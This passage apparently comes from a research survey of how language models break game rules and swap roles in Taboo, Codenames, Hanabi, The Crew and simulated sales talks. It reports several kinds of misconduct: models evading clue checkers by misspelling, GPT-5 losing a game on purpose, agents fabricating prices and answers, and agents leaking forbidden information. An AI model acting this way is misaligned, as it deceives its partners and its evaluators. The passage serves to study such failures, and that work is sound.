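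Imitation helped the model follow the rules of games it had practised, but the model finished slightly fewer new games. Its score on a general test of following instructions also fell, from 76.88 to 67.25. Reinforcement learning left that score almost unchanged and raised the share of new games played by about 13 percentage points. Oddly, it did not raise the share of trained games played.

Imitation may generalise poorly because the transcripts contain only successes, so the model isn't trained on mistakes and their consequences. But preference training did include worse moves, and it helped no more with new games than imitation did. Horst and colleagues suggest that a model has to play for itself, and that one that only imitates may fit the formats of particular games too closely.

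A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, gained more from imitation. Its share of games played rose from 64.57% to 81.57% in games it was trained on and from 82.29% to 85.57% in new ones, though its score on the instruction test also fell. Horst and colleagues lacked the resources to try reinforcement learning on it. These shares are averages over several games and also reflect formatting errors, so they don't show whether the trained models used fewer forbidden words in Taboo.

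### One-word clues in Codenames

Codenames has a board of 25 words and two teams, each with a codemaster and a guesser. Nine words belong to the red team, eight to the blue team and seven to neither. The remaining word is the "assassin", and a team that picks it loses the game. The guessers see the words, but only the codemasters know which type each one is. On each turn, a codemaster gives a clue and the number of words it refers to. The clue must be a single English word related in meaning to the intended words. It cannot be derived from a word on the board, or have a word on the board derived from it.

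The two players on a Codenames team cooperate, and some experiments leave out the opposing team. In *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval tested teams both with and without opponents. *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames* (2025) describes tests against an opponent that always plays the same way, because the same game can turn out differently each time when the opponent is a language model.

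Stephenson and colleagues began with 15 models but kept only nine. Many of the smaller ones gave so many invalid clues or guesses that their games often became random. Invalid answers were fairly rare among the nine, but the paper gives no rate, and these models had already shown they could follow the rules.

A program checked the clues, again by comparing letters, and rejected any clue that contained a word still on the board or was contained in one. This correctly rules out "Bonfire" when FIRE is on the board, but the program also rejected "Education" because it contains CAT.

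The check can miss violations too. The paper's example board includes ALPS, CHINA, KNIFE and CAR. "Alpine", "Chinese" and "Knives" derive from the first three, but the program would accept them because the spelling changes. It would reject "Carpet", which is unrelated to CAR. On the same board, o1-preview gave the clue "Hogwarts" for three words, and its partner correctly chose SCHOOL, SPELL and LION. Players could dispute whether the name of a fictional school is an English word, but the program doesn't test for that. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also evade the check by misspelling a forbidden word, though they think this is unlikely unless a person encourages it.

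Under the official rules, an invalid clue ends the team's turn, and the other team gets one of its words without having to guess it. Stephenson and colleagues dropped this penalty, partly because language models sometimes add extra text to an otherwise good clue. Instead, the program told the codemaster that its clue was invalid and asked for another, up to ten times. No codemaster used up all ten attempts, but guessers did a few times, and the program then chose a word for them at random.

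In one such loop, the clue was "Transparent" and Llama 3.1 first chose ICE, which wasn't on the board. It then kept replying that ice was not an option but snow was somewhat transparent, when it only had to say "SNOW". Stephenson and colleagues suspect that seeing its earlier replies made the model more likely to repeat their format.

The retries keep the game going but hide the violations. A codemaster that needs nine attempts for every clue can get the same score as one that gives a valid clue the first time, and its partner sees only the accepted clue. The program could easily have counted the rejected clues. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that later versions could remove the retries to make rule-following part of the test.

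The rules of Codenames let a guesser choose one word more than the clue's number, and o1-preview and o1-mini did so in 14.2% and 16.0% of their turns. In one game, the clue was "Wizard" for one word. The guesser correctly chose STAFF, then chose HOOD, which belonged to the other team. People rarely use the extra guess this way, and Stephenson and colleagues think the model may not have understood what the number was for. Even so, o1-preview had the best average score of the nine models in the single-team game.

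### A confused player that won

*GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Taboo that isn't cooperative. A person has a secret word and tries to make the model say it within five messages, without using the word themselves. The model has to answer the person's questions and may not ask any. It wins if it guesses the word or gets through all five messages without saying it. A program searches both players' messages for the secret word.

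In one session with Mistral Large, the person first hinted that the thing "originates from the field". The model asked for more clues. After another hint, it asked whether the ingredient was common in cooking or baking. When the person said yes, the model told them to start the game by asking a question. The person objected that they thought they were the one asking the questions, but the model again told them to ask their first question. In the fifth and last message, the person asked what questions they were supposed to ask. The program recorded the model as the winner because it had never said the secret word.

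The model twice took over the person's role by asking questions. The person added to the confusion by giving hints in their first two messages, when the rules called for questions. They did notice that something was wrong with the roles, but the program checked only for the secret word. The violation even helped the model, because the person spent three of the five messages answering its question or trying to sort out the confusion.

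Hu and colleagues point out that a model can win Taboo by refusing to answer. Mistral Large won 66% of its Taboo games, just behind the top model, GPT-4o, at 67%. In the two other games they tested, where a model has to commit to an answer, Mistral Large won 2% of its games in one and none in the other.

To measure reasoning separately, Hu and colleagues went back through each conversation and asked the model to list the most likely secret words after every message. Mistral Large ranked last of the five models on this test. The test better measures whether a model understood the hints, but it still wouldn't count cases where a player mixed up the roles.

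### What a stopped game leaves out

Stopping a game at the first violation prevents the players from profiting from an illegal clue, and the violation lowers the share of games played to completion. In COMMA's cash-machine puzzle, by contrast, a solver can give away its PIN and still get full marks.

But when the program stops a game of Taboo, nobody learns whether the guesser would have objected to the clue or just used it, or whether the describer would have broken the rule again. The retries in Codenames also hide the partner's reaction, and a program that offers players a menu of legal moves prevents violations entirely. When people play Taboo, an opponent usually looks at the card and calls out forbidden words, so the guesser doesn't need to notice them.

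To test the guesser, researchers could tell it that clues may not contain any form of the target word. They could then let an illegal clue through, privately record the violation and, after the guesser finds the answer, ask it whether the clue was legal. Letting the game continue wouldn't be enough on its own, because the guesser isn't otherwise told about the ban. Showing it the forbidden words would make the game too easy, because "cold", "snow" and "season" practically give away "winter".

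A guesser that had just answered "winter" to "a wintry time of year" would have enough information to notice the violation. It couldn't know that "cold" was also forbidden, so the test would have to leave out violations involving related words. The test would also need some legal clues, to identify guessers that object to every clue. The game could still count as aborted in the official score, which would keep the results comparable with earlier ones.

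## Card games with restricted hints: Hanabi and The Crew

Hanabi and The Crew allow so few kinds of message that a program can list every legal one. A Codenames clue can be almost any English word, so a program can't easily judge whether it breaks the rules. The restrictions in Hanabi and The Crew rule out some of the violations in earlier sections. Hanabi players can't ask unanswerable questions, because the game doesn't let them ask questions at all. They also can't make up which cards a hint points to, because the program works that out. Players can still try illegal moves, which the program usually blocks, and they can make legal moves based on a misunderstanding.

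### What a Hanabi hint conveys

Hanabi has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds a stack in each colour from 1 to 5 and scores a point per card, so the maximum is 25.

On each turn in Hanabi, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or one number and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and each discard returns one. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit its stack, the team loses one of its three lives.

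Suppose the game has just begun, and the partner holds a red 3, a yellow 1, a white 3, a blue 2 and a white 1, in that order. All the stacks are empty, so the team needs 1s.

| Message to the partner | Legal? | What the partner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Your second and fifth cards are 1s | Yes | Either card is safe to play now |
| Your second card is yellow | Yes | It could be any yellow card from 1 to 5 |
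| Your third and fifth cards are white | Yes | Their colour, but not their numbers |
| Your second card is a 1 | No, it leaves out the fifth card | The second card is safe to play |
| You have no green cards | No, a hint must match at least one card | What colour all five cards are not |
| Your second card is a yellow 1 | No, it gives both colour and number | Exactly what the card is |

The hint about 1s is the most useful legal one, but it leaves a small risk. If the second card turns out to be yellow, the fifth could be another yellow 1. The chance of this is 2 in 14 if the partner can see no other 1s. Naming both cards in full would remove the risk but is illegal.

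The hint about yellow is less useful if the partner takes it literally. Three of the ten yellow cards are 1s, so if the partner can see no other yellow cards, the second card has a 30% chance of being playable. An experienced partner might play it anyway, because someone probably wouldn't use a token on that card without a reason.

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much such reasoning matters. For each card played, it calculates the chance of failure from the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. In 425 online games between people, cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this predicted. In games between simple rule-based programs, they failed 0.6 points more often than predicted. The people played on a site whose community publishes its conventions for hints, so casual players would probably show a smaller difference.

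Conveying this extra information is within the rules, because the player only chose between legal hints and the partner drew a conclusion. Researchers sometimes encourage it. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), for example, gives language models a set of such conventions in the prompt along with the rules.

### Seventeen models and three levels of help

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models with three levels of help. Each model played in teams of two to five copies of itself.

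| What the player receives | Watson | Sherlock | Mycroft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hints about its own cards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What its partners know from hints | Yes | Yes | No |
| What past hints rule out for each card | No | Yes | No |
| Detailed advice on strategy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Its own notes from its last turn | No | No | Yes |

At the first two levels, each model played ten games with each number of players. Reasoning models generally scored above 13 and non-reasoning models below 10. The extra help in Sherlock raised the scores of most reasoning models but lowered the scores of all but one non-reasoning model. The non-reasoning models often became confused when they had to calculate probabilities.

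Ramesh and colleagues report that the best models score about 15 points out of 25 in Hanabi, while specialist human players score more than 20. Some models did better with the full Sherlock help, such as Grok-3-mini, which averaged 18.0 in three-player games. All 17 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

The comparison with ordinary players is less clear. Ramesh and colleagues collected 80,699 scores from a board-game website. The best models rank near the bottom quarter of human results in the appendix that presents these data, but at about the 75th percentile in another appendix. The first ranking is probably right, since the same appendix also describes the models as falling short of the median.

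### Losing track of the cards

In Mycroft, a player has to work out for itself what everyone knows and write it down for its next turn. Four of the strongest reasoning models played at this level, and all scored lower than in Sherlock. Scores fell by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A model judge then compared the notes of two models with the program's record of what each player could know. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grok-3-mini scored 0.459 and o4-mini 0.252. The judge was also o4-mini, though its prompt included the correct answers. Ramesh and colleagues could probably have used a script instead, because both the notes and the correct answers are lists of possible colours and numbers.

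In one of their transcripts of a five-player game, for example, o4-mini correctly noted that its first card couldn't be yellow or a 2. On its next turn, it listed both as possible again, although nothing had happened to justify the change. It then discarded the card, explaining that it knew no more about that card than about one it had just drawn, and that no hint would give a teammate a safe play.

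Both reasons were wrong. The next player held a blue 2 and already knew it was blue. The blue stack was at 1 and the team had two tokens left, so a hint about 2s would have told that player the card was safe to play. The agent's false belief about its own card contributed to a poor but legal move, though overlooking the hint was probably the bigger mistake.

Ramesh and colleagues don't count how often this happens. The lower scores in Mycroft suggest that false beliefs lose players points, but the players also had less information about their partners at that level, so bad notes may not explain the whole drop.

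### Legal plays that make no sense

In other cases, the model had correctly identified its card and still misplayed it. With the green stack at 2, one model played a green 5 and claimed that this would add three points. Another played a yellow 5 on a yellow stack, also at 2, while noting that the next card should be a 3. The team lost a life and the only yellow 5 in the deck. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that advice to save important cards such as 5s confused the model, but that advice was a reason to keep the card.

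The program accepted both moves because a player may play any card it holds. The Sherlock prompt is confusing on this point because its "Illegal Moves" section describes playing a card that doesn't fit, while the list of legal moves includes every card in the player's hand.

This wording may have misled a small, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which Ramesh and colleagues tested separately and later trained. Its partner held the five cards in the example above, and all the stacks were empty. The model treated every play as illegal because no stack had been started. It also treated its partner's cards as visible to the partner, which contradicts the central rule of Hanabi and made any hint seem pointless.

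The model therefore decided to discard a card. It then noticed that the list of legal moves contained no discards, because a team can't discard when it has all eight hint tokens. It instead gave a hint about 3s, which pointed to two cards that nobody could play yet. Because the list prevented the illegal move, the record of moves shows only a legal but useless hint, and the confusion is visible only in the model's explanation.

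After training on games by o3 and Grok-3-mini, the same model gave the hint about 1s in this position, and its partner played a 1 on the next turn. In its explanation, the model still wrongly predicted that the hint would point to one card instead of two.

### Invalid replies in the 17-model study

Language models can reply with an illegal move even when they are given a list of legal ones. Ramesh and colleagues mention that GPT-4o occasionally gave invalid moves and that Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models sometimes used the wrong format. Their code prompts the model again until it gets a valid reply. If that keeps failing, the code rebuilds the game from the valid moves so far and continues. They don't report how many replies were invalid.

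As in Codenames, retries can hide a lot of rule-breaking. Suppose a model proposes an illegal move on 20% of its attempts, each attempt is independent, and the program allows four attempts per turn. The chance that all four fail is

$$0.2^4 = 0.0016,$$

or about one turn in 625. Most models in the study averaged more than 60 turns per game with the Watson prompt. In a game of 60 turns, this imaginary model would begin about 12 turns with an illegal proposal, but it would run out of attempts only about once in ten games.

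The partner doesn't see the rejected moves. It sees when a card fails to fit, but the rules don't let it ask why someone played that card.

### Playing The Crew

The Crew uses a similar design. Its deck has 40 cards: four suits numbered 1 to 9, and four "rockets", which beat all other cards. Players take turns playing one card each, and must match the suit of the first card if they can. The highest card of that suit wins the round, called a trick, unless someone plays a rocket.

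Players in The Crew share a goal but may not discuss their cards. Once per mission, each player may show one card that isn't a rocket and indicate whether it is their highest, lowest or only card of its suit. A player with the green 4, 6 and 8 could show the 8 as the highest or the 4 as the lowest, but has no legal way to tell anyone about the 6.

*LLMs play the Crew* is an online account of an experiment with eight OpenAI models. On every turn, a program gives the player the rules, the state of the game, its hand and its valid options. The player chooses an option, writes a short explanation and may leave itself a note for the next turn. If the choice is invalid, the program explains the problem and asks again. The account reports success rates but not the number of invalid replies.

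Teams of four copies of the same model played ten versions of the first mission of The Crew, ten times each. One player, the commander, had to win the trick that contained a particular card. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, won every easy and medium game and 73% of the hard ones. None of the other models did better than random play on the hard versions.

Some of the losing moves were legal but showed confusion about roles. In one game, the commander was winning the crucial trick with the green 7. GPT-4.1-Nano, a teammate, held the green 4 and the green 8. It noted that the commander had to win, then played the 8 to "help him secure the win" and took the trick itself. In this report's terms, it took over its partner's task. The program accepted the card because the move was legal, and recorded a failed mission.

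In one game of The Crew, GPT-5 lost on purpose because it wrongly concluded that the team could not win. As commander, it had to win a trick with the green 1, and it knew from a teammate's legal and accurate message that the teammate's only green card was a 3. GPT-5 reasoned that this teammate would always be able to beat the 1, so it played the 1 at once to let the team restart. But if GPT-5 had waited, the teammate could have got rid of the 3 in another trick first.

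### Checking a move before playing it

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) had already tried to prevent such mistakes in Hanabi. It gave the model a list of legal actions and used a program to filter out impossible ones. It also added a verification step, in which the model had to check that its chosen action followed the rules and wouldn't end the game immediately.

| Version of GPT-4-turbo | Average score | Games that ended with no lives left |
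|---|---|---|
| No extra steps | 4.33 | All |
| With verification | 10.33 | None |
| With verification and a step to interpret the partner's move | 13.33 | None |

The averages seem to come from only three games each, but the change is large, from losing every life in every game to never losing them all. The check covers both rules and safety, and the scores don't separate the two. Since the program already filtered out impossible actions, most of the improvement probably came from avoiding legal plays that would have lost a life.

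The model does this checking itself, unlike the Einstein puzzle players, who had a separate rule checker. But the program does show the player which card each stack needs next. Agashe and colleagues added this because models often got it wrong.

### What a list of legal moves does to the count

The interface can affect whether illegal moves lose games, as chess shows. In the chess test described in *Game Arena* (2026), the program doesn't list the legal moves, and a player loses after four failed attempts at a move. *AutoHarness* (2026) reports that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a 2025 chess competition on Kaggle's Game Arena. When the same model played Hanabi for Ramesh and colleagues, illegal moves couldn't lose it a game because it had a list of legal moves and could retry.

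At the other extreme, Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, had two models play Exploding Kittens, a competitive card game with hidden hands, and gave them a list of allowed moves. Gemma-4-31B chose an illegal move 21 times in 135,319, or about once in 6,400 moves, and Qwen3-30B never did. The program counted the illegal moves and replaced them.

The difference isn't due to the list alone, because legal moves are harder to work out in chess than in Hanabi. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that models sometimes chose an illegal move even when they had just received a list of the legal ones. Of the errors it recorded, 37.9% were illegal moves and 62.1% were replies that the program couldn't interpret.

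Still, when a game lists the legal moves, a low count of illegal moves mainly shows that a model can choose from the list. It doesn't show that the model knows the rules, as the Qwen3 player that favored discarding illustrates. A count of zero can also mean that the program failed to enforce a rule. Fukushima and colleagues found that the interface in an older set of Hanabi games had let AI players other than language models give themselves 15 hints.

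Researchers could measure the effect of listing the legal moves by having the same model play the same Hanabi positions with and without the list, and recording its first reply to each. Without the list, the model would have to remember that it can't discard with eight hint tokens, give a hint with none, or name a colour that its partner doesn't have. Counting formatting errors separately would show how many failures involved the rules of Hanabi.

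### Free text beside the hints

None of these experiments lets players chat, but most ask them to write something. In The Crew and the 17-model study, players explain their moves, and some keep notes for themselves. In *LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a player writes down the reason for each hint, and a model judge later compares it with the partner's interpretation. The comparison would make little sense if the partner could read the reason first.

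Such text is harmless while it stays private, but it can contain what the rules forbid a player to reveal. When the trained Qwen3 model gave its hint about 1s, its explanation named the yellow 1 in its partner's hand, although the hint didn't give the colour. If the partner had also received the explanation, it would have learned as much as from the illegal hint in the table.

This could happen without any player trying to cheat, for example if a developer gave a team of agents a shared memory. The program would still report that every hint was legal.

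Ramesh and colleagues' Sherlock and Mycroft prompts forbid players to share "illegal or extraneous information", but the models had no channel for sharing it, so the results don't show whether the models would obey. Adding a chat channel to Hanabi could test this. A program could easily detect a message that names a card in the partner's hand, but a human or a model would have to judge a message such as "trust me and play the next one".

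## Agents that take over their partner's role in conversation

These experiments use simulated tasks, such as booking a hotel room, rather than games with a shared score. Each agent has an assigned role and private instructions, and the two agents often have different goals. The experiments measure role reversal directly, unlike those with games. In COMMA, an expert acting as the solver is only one of several kinds of error. Unlike the trolls in the shared kitchen, none of the agents here is told to leave its role.

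### Customers who talk like sellers

Shekkizhar and colleagues call role reversal "echoing", because the agent mirrors its partner. They studied it in hotel bookings, car sales, supply-chain purchases and medical consultations. The customers were played by 22 versions of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, counting different reasoning settings separately. Each was paired with three seller models, and the 66 pairs produced more than 2,500 conversations.

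In the hotel task, the customer wants a king bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150 a night, and gains a point for every dollar it saves. The hotel gains points for completing a booking, making a profit and selling extras. Neither may reveal its scoring rules, and they interact only through messages.

An agent counts as echoing if one of its messages fits the partner's role better than its own. Giving in during a negotiation doesn't count. In one booking, the hotel told "Mr. Smith" that his room was confirmed at $140. The customer, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, told Mr. Smith the same thing and added "We look forward to welcoming you".

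In a car sale, the dealer asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered that it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer didn't notice that the customer was setting the price on the dealer's behalf, called this a great deal, and went to start the paperwork. The customer got $1,000 off, so a role reversal doesn't always hurt the agent that makes it.

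A record of completed deals wouldn't reveal these role reversals. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for them only in conversations that ended successfully, which were about 93% of the total.

### Rates by model and setting

The table shows how often reversals occurred in the three sales settings, and when they began on average.

| Customer model | Conversations with a reversal | Turn of first reversal |
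|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the setting | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | About 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | About 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | – |

Across all models, the first reversal came at turn 7.6 on average. For some models, the reversal rate depended heavily on the setting. GPT-4o reversed roles in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply-chain purchases, and the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 varied by about 43 percentage points.

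Reversals were rarer in the medical consultation. GPT-5 had a rate of 2% and the Gemini models 15–18%, while most other models had none. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority helps both agents keep their roles, but Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose to 30%. Reversals are harder to identify in this setting, since a well-informed patient may sound a little like a doctor. One patient went well beyond that, telling the doctor that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like".

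Extended reasoning reduced role reversal only slightly. Models reversed roles in 37.7% of conversations without it, and in 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% with low, medium and high reasoning effort.

### Checking the judge

These rates depend on GPT-4o, which judged the conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that it agreed with people on 91.1% of 150 conversations, but no whole number out of 150 rounds to 91.1%. The detailed results fit 90 conversations, 30 from each sales setting. People would then have confirmed 39 of the 45 reversals that GPT-4o reported, and found two more among the 45 conversations where it had reported none.

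Half of the sample was positive and half negative, so a judge that guessed would agree with people about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.911 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.822.$$

Other judges gave quite different totals. On a sample of 100 conversations from each setting, GPT-4o reported reversals in 28.0%, Claude Haiku in 40.9% and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o may have underestimated the problem, but the human check suggests otherwise. Correcting the 28.0% for both kinds of mistake gives about 27%, so the other judges probably overcounted reversals. However, the check is small, and the human readers worked from the same instructions as the judge.

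### What reduced the rate

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three descriptions of each role. The shortest customer description only identified the agent as a customer agent. The longest added that the agent represented only the customer and had no responsibility for the hotel's success. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of taking over its partner's role stayed between 64% and 73% with all three descriptions, and the results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

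This was a weaker test of prompting than it seems, because the rest of the customer's prompt stayed the same. It still included the line "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which describes a hotel's powers, and a promise of a commission for the customer. A model could also take "customer agent" to mean someone who works in customer service. All the models received the same wording, so it can't explain why some reversed roles far more often than others, but it may have raised the rates overall.

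Structured replies worked better. The agent had to put its role in one field and its message in another, and the program passed on only the message. The rate fell to about 9% for the GPT and Claude models. Technical problems kept the Gemini models, which include the worst performer, out of this test, so the 9% isn't comparable with the averages above.

Another attempt to keep agents in their roles failed. Every few turns, the program added a reminder of the agent's role to the end of the agent's own last message in its history. The agents began to copy the reminder into their new messages. One customer spoke like a hotel clerk, asked if it could help with anything else, and then added that it was a customer agent. The placement of the reminder seems to have caused the failure, since the structured replies also made agents restate their role and did help.

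### Three causes read from reasoning traces

Shekkizhar and colleagues also read the reasoning that some models produced before replying. They identify three likely causes of the takeover: the model infers its role from the conversation, it confuses its own goal with keeping the conversation smooth, or its habit of being helpful overrides its instructions.

Their example of the first cause is a supply-chain purchase in which OpenAI's o3 played the customer. The seller had no details about a certain type of battery cell and offered general guidance. The customer then took over the seller's role, writing "Great news—we can meet your requirements" and proposing to supply 100,000 cells at $3.20 each within 25 days. It had apparently made up the price and delivery date.

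The reasoning printed with this example doesn't include the step where o3 changes sides. In it, o3 weighs quality against cost, plans to ask suppliers for quotes and correctly refers to itself as a customer agent. It mentions steel tubing and industrial fasteners but no battery cells, so the reasoning may come from another point in the conversation. Perhaps o3 supplied a proposal because one was needed and the seller had none, which would fit the first cause.

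For the second cause, Shekkizhar and colleagues quote Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the customer, at the end of a hotel booking. The model writes that the booking is confirmed and the offer "safely tucked away" in its system, and plans a polite goodbye. They take this to mean that the customer treats confirming the booking as its own job. But customer agents had a tool for storing offers, so the remark could be true. The model also writes that "the user" wouldn't care about its utility score, which is more telling. The user seems to be the hotel, so the customer may have treated the seller as the person it was there to serve.

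The evidence for the third cause is similar. In another booking, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned to send details to the user "to keep things flowing", which could reflect a habit of helping or just politeness.

Traces like these can suggest causes but not establish them. Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning often seems to justify a decision the model has already made. OpenAI and Google also show developers summaries of these models' reasoning rather than the full text. And there is no count of how often the same phrases appear when the customer keeps its role. If phrases about keeping things flowing are just as common in those conversations, they don't explain why other customers switch roles.

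### Changing the labels

A better way to test a cause is to change only that cause, as Luo and Laban (2026) did in *SPASM* with the labels on the conversation history. Developers train chat models on conversations that label each message as coming from the user or the assistant. When two models talk to each other, each agent's own messages are the ones its partner receives, so a single set of labels can't suit both.

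Luo and Laban simulated clients seeking advice on matters such as money or relationships. In the ordinary version, the client received the conversation history with standard role labels. In the other, the program relabelled each message as the agent's own or its partner's, without changing the words or their order. Luo and Laban tested nine pairings of GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, with 150 conversations per pairing in each version.

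Human readers found role reversals in 9% to 82% of the ordinary conversations, depending on the pairing, but none in the relabelled conversations, all of which they read. Confusing labels can therefore cause many reversals, and a small change in the software can prevent them. Luo and Laban's model judge still flagged reversals in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations. False alarms at that rate would matter for a model like GPT-5, whose reported reversal rate is only 2–10%, though that figure comes from a different judge.

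The labels probably don't explain all the reversals in the sales conversations. The failed reminder relied on finding the last "assistant" message in each agent's history, so the agents' own messages seem to have been labeled correctly already. Their partner's messages would then have been labeled as coming from the "user", whom assistants learn to help.

### The habit of being an assistant

Other research supports the idea that assistant training makes it difficult for models to play the customer. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that models trained as assistants are poor at simulating users, and that better assistants are worse at it.

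Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this habit in a model's internal activity. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's, then calculated the average difference in its activations between the two. Most of the 20 assistant-like traits they tested, such as being accommodating or cooperative, pointed weakly away from the user's side.

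Jeong and colleagues then pushed the model towards the user's side as it wrote requests. This raised the requests' resemblance to a real user's from 1.51 to 3.76 on a five-point scale, and pushing the other way lowered it to 1.05. Because this was an intervention, it is better evidence of cause than a reasoning trace, but it concerns writing style rather than role reversal. They also found that the user-side activity weakened during long simulations, which would fit a customer gradually coming to sound like an assistant.

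Assistant training can't easily explain the differences between models. GPT-5 reversed roles much less often than GPT-4o, but it should have done so more often if better assistants always made worse customers. Later training may have taught GPT-5 to follow its assigned role more closely.

### Do longer conversations cause reversals?

An earlier paper, *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024), linked role reversals to longer conversations. It examined conversations from CAMEL, a 2023 system in which an "AI user" gives instructions and an "AI assistant" carries them out. Conversations with a role reversal averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 in the whole dataset. The gap was smaller in Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiment, at 9.6 turns with a reversal and 8.7 without.

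Longer conversations would contain more reversals even if length did no harm, because they offer more chances. If the risk at every turn is $h$, the chance of at least one reversal in $n$ turns is

$$1 - (1 - h)^n.$$

If each turn carries an independent 4% risk of reversal, the chance of at least one reversal is about 34% over 10 turns and 56% over 20. A reversal might also make a conversation longer, for example when a customer agent that has just confirmed its own booking asks if it can help with anything else.

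The timing of first reversals suggests that the risk rises as a conversation goes on. If the risk were constant, the first six messages would contain at least as many first reversals as any later six, because every conversation includes the opening messages. Das and colleagues found very few in the first six. In the sales conversations, a constant risk would put the average first reversal at around turn 5, but the actual average was turn 7.6.

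However, the risk of an agent taking over its partner's role may come from the stage of the conversation rather than its length. Hotel bookings end with confirmations and thanks, and customers such as the one booking for Mr. Smith copied the hotel's phrases at that stage.

Confusion also seems to contribute to role reversals in CAMEL. Das and colleagues call a message an interruption if it lacks the expected format, as many apologies and messages of praise do. They found reversals in 8.22% of conversations with interruptions and 2.94% of all conversations. About 26% of conversations had an interruption, so the rate without one was about 1.1%. When a conversation had both, the interruption came first in 88.8% of cases.

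In one example, the AI user was an accountant and its assistant was an actor. The accountant asked the actor to enter some expenses, and the actor agreed. The accountant then apologised for a supposed error and asked the actor to repeat the last instruction. When the actor did, the accountant treated it as an order and promised to enter the expenses itself, and the actor replied, "Next request, please."

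Das and colleagues detected reversals by searching for the words "Instruction:" and "Solution:" in the wrong player's messages, so they would have missed any reversal without those words. Only the AI user reversed roles, and customers did so more often than sellers. In both cases, the agent in the less assistant-like role was more likely to reverse roles.

Length alone isn't enough to cause a reversal, because Luo and Laban's relabelled conversations could run to 20 messages and had none. To separate the effect of length from that of stage, researchers could have the customer and the hotel chat about something else for ten turns before bargaining. If reversals still clustered around the confirmation, the stage would be the better explanation.

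### A much lower rate in teams with a shared goal

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a far lower figure. It sorts the failures in 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. "Disobey role specification", which covers any breach of an agent's responsibilities or limits, including acting like another agent, made up 1.5% of them. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, one agent ended a discussion without the consent of the agent playing chief executive. Making the agents respect their roles increased ChatDev's success rate by 9.4%.

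Human annotators agreed well on the failure types, with a kappa of 0.88. A model annotator reached 0.77, and agreement was 0.79 on systems that Cemri and colleagues hadn't used to develop the categories. These figures cover all 14 types together, so they are weak evidence of how reliably annotators recognise a type this rare.

The 1.5% can't be compared directly with the rates for customers and sellers because it is a share of all failures, not of conversations. If each conversation had two failures on average, up to 3% of conversations would contain a role violation. That is still far below the rates for most of the customers.

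The tasks probably explain much of the remaining difference. Cemri and colleagues studied teams that write software or solve mathematics problems. Programming and testing are the kind of work that assistants learn to do, and no agent has to resist a partner with opposing interests. Shekkizhar and colleagues also looked specifically for reversals, whereas a reader choosing among 14 labels might record a reversal as something else, such as drifting off the task.

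### Newer agents with private information

The models in the sales experiment date from 2025 or earlier. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in more than 2,500 runs of tasks such as legal work and contract negotiation. They don't report how often agents reversed roles, but they found unanswerable requests and fabricated answers.

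Some agents had documents that their partner couldn't see, but asked the partner to analyse them. One partner replied "I do NOT hold the prime contract" and suggested that the files were on the other agent's machine. Other partners based their analysis on assumptions and never mentioned that they hadn't seen the documents.

The agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but none of them went back to a source to check a partner's factual claim in any of the runs. The researchers relied partly on automated labels, so they may have missed a few cases. In a dispute over a service outage, the two sides filed matching $24,000 settlements that passed all ten outcome checks. The vendor's agent had broken its instructions by revealing the cause of the outage to argue its case.

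## A cook who takes over other players' jobs: an Overcooked team experiment

The customers who started talking like hotel clerks had not been told to, so it is hard to say what their partners should have noticed, or when. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, published in November 2026, Heo, Kim and Suh gave four agents jobs in a shared kitchen and secretly instructed one of them to misbehave. Because the researchers knew the culprit from the start, they could check whether its teammates named it, whether they worked out what it was doing, and whether the team recovered.

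### Four cooks with fixed jobs

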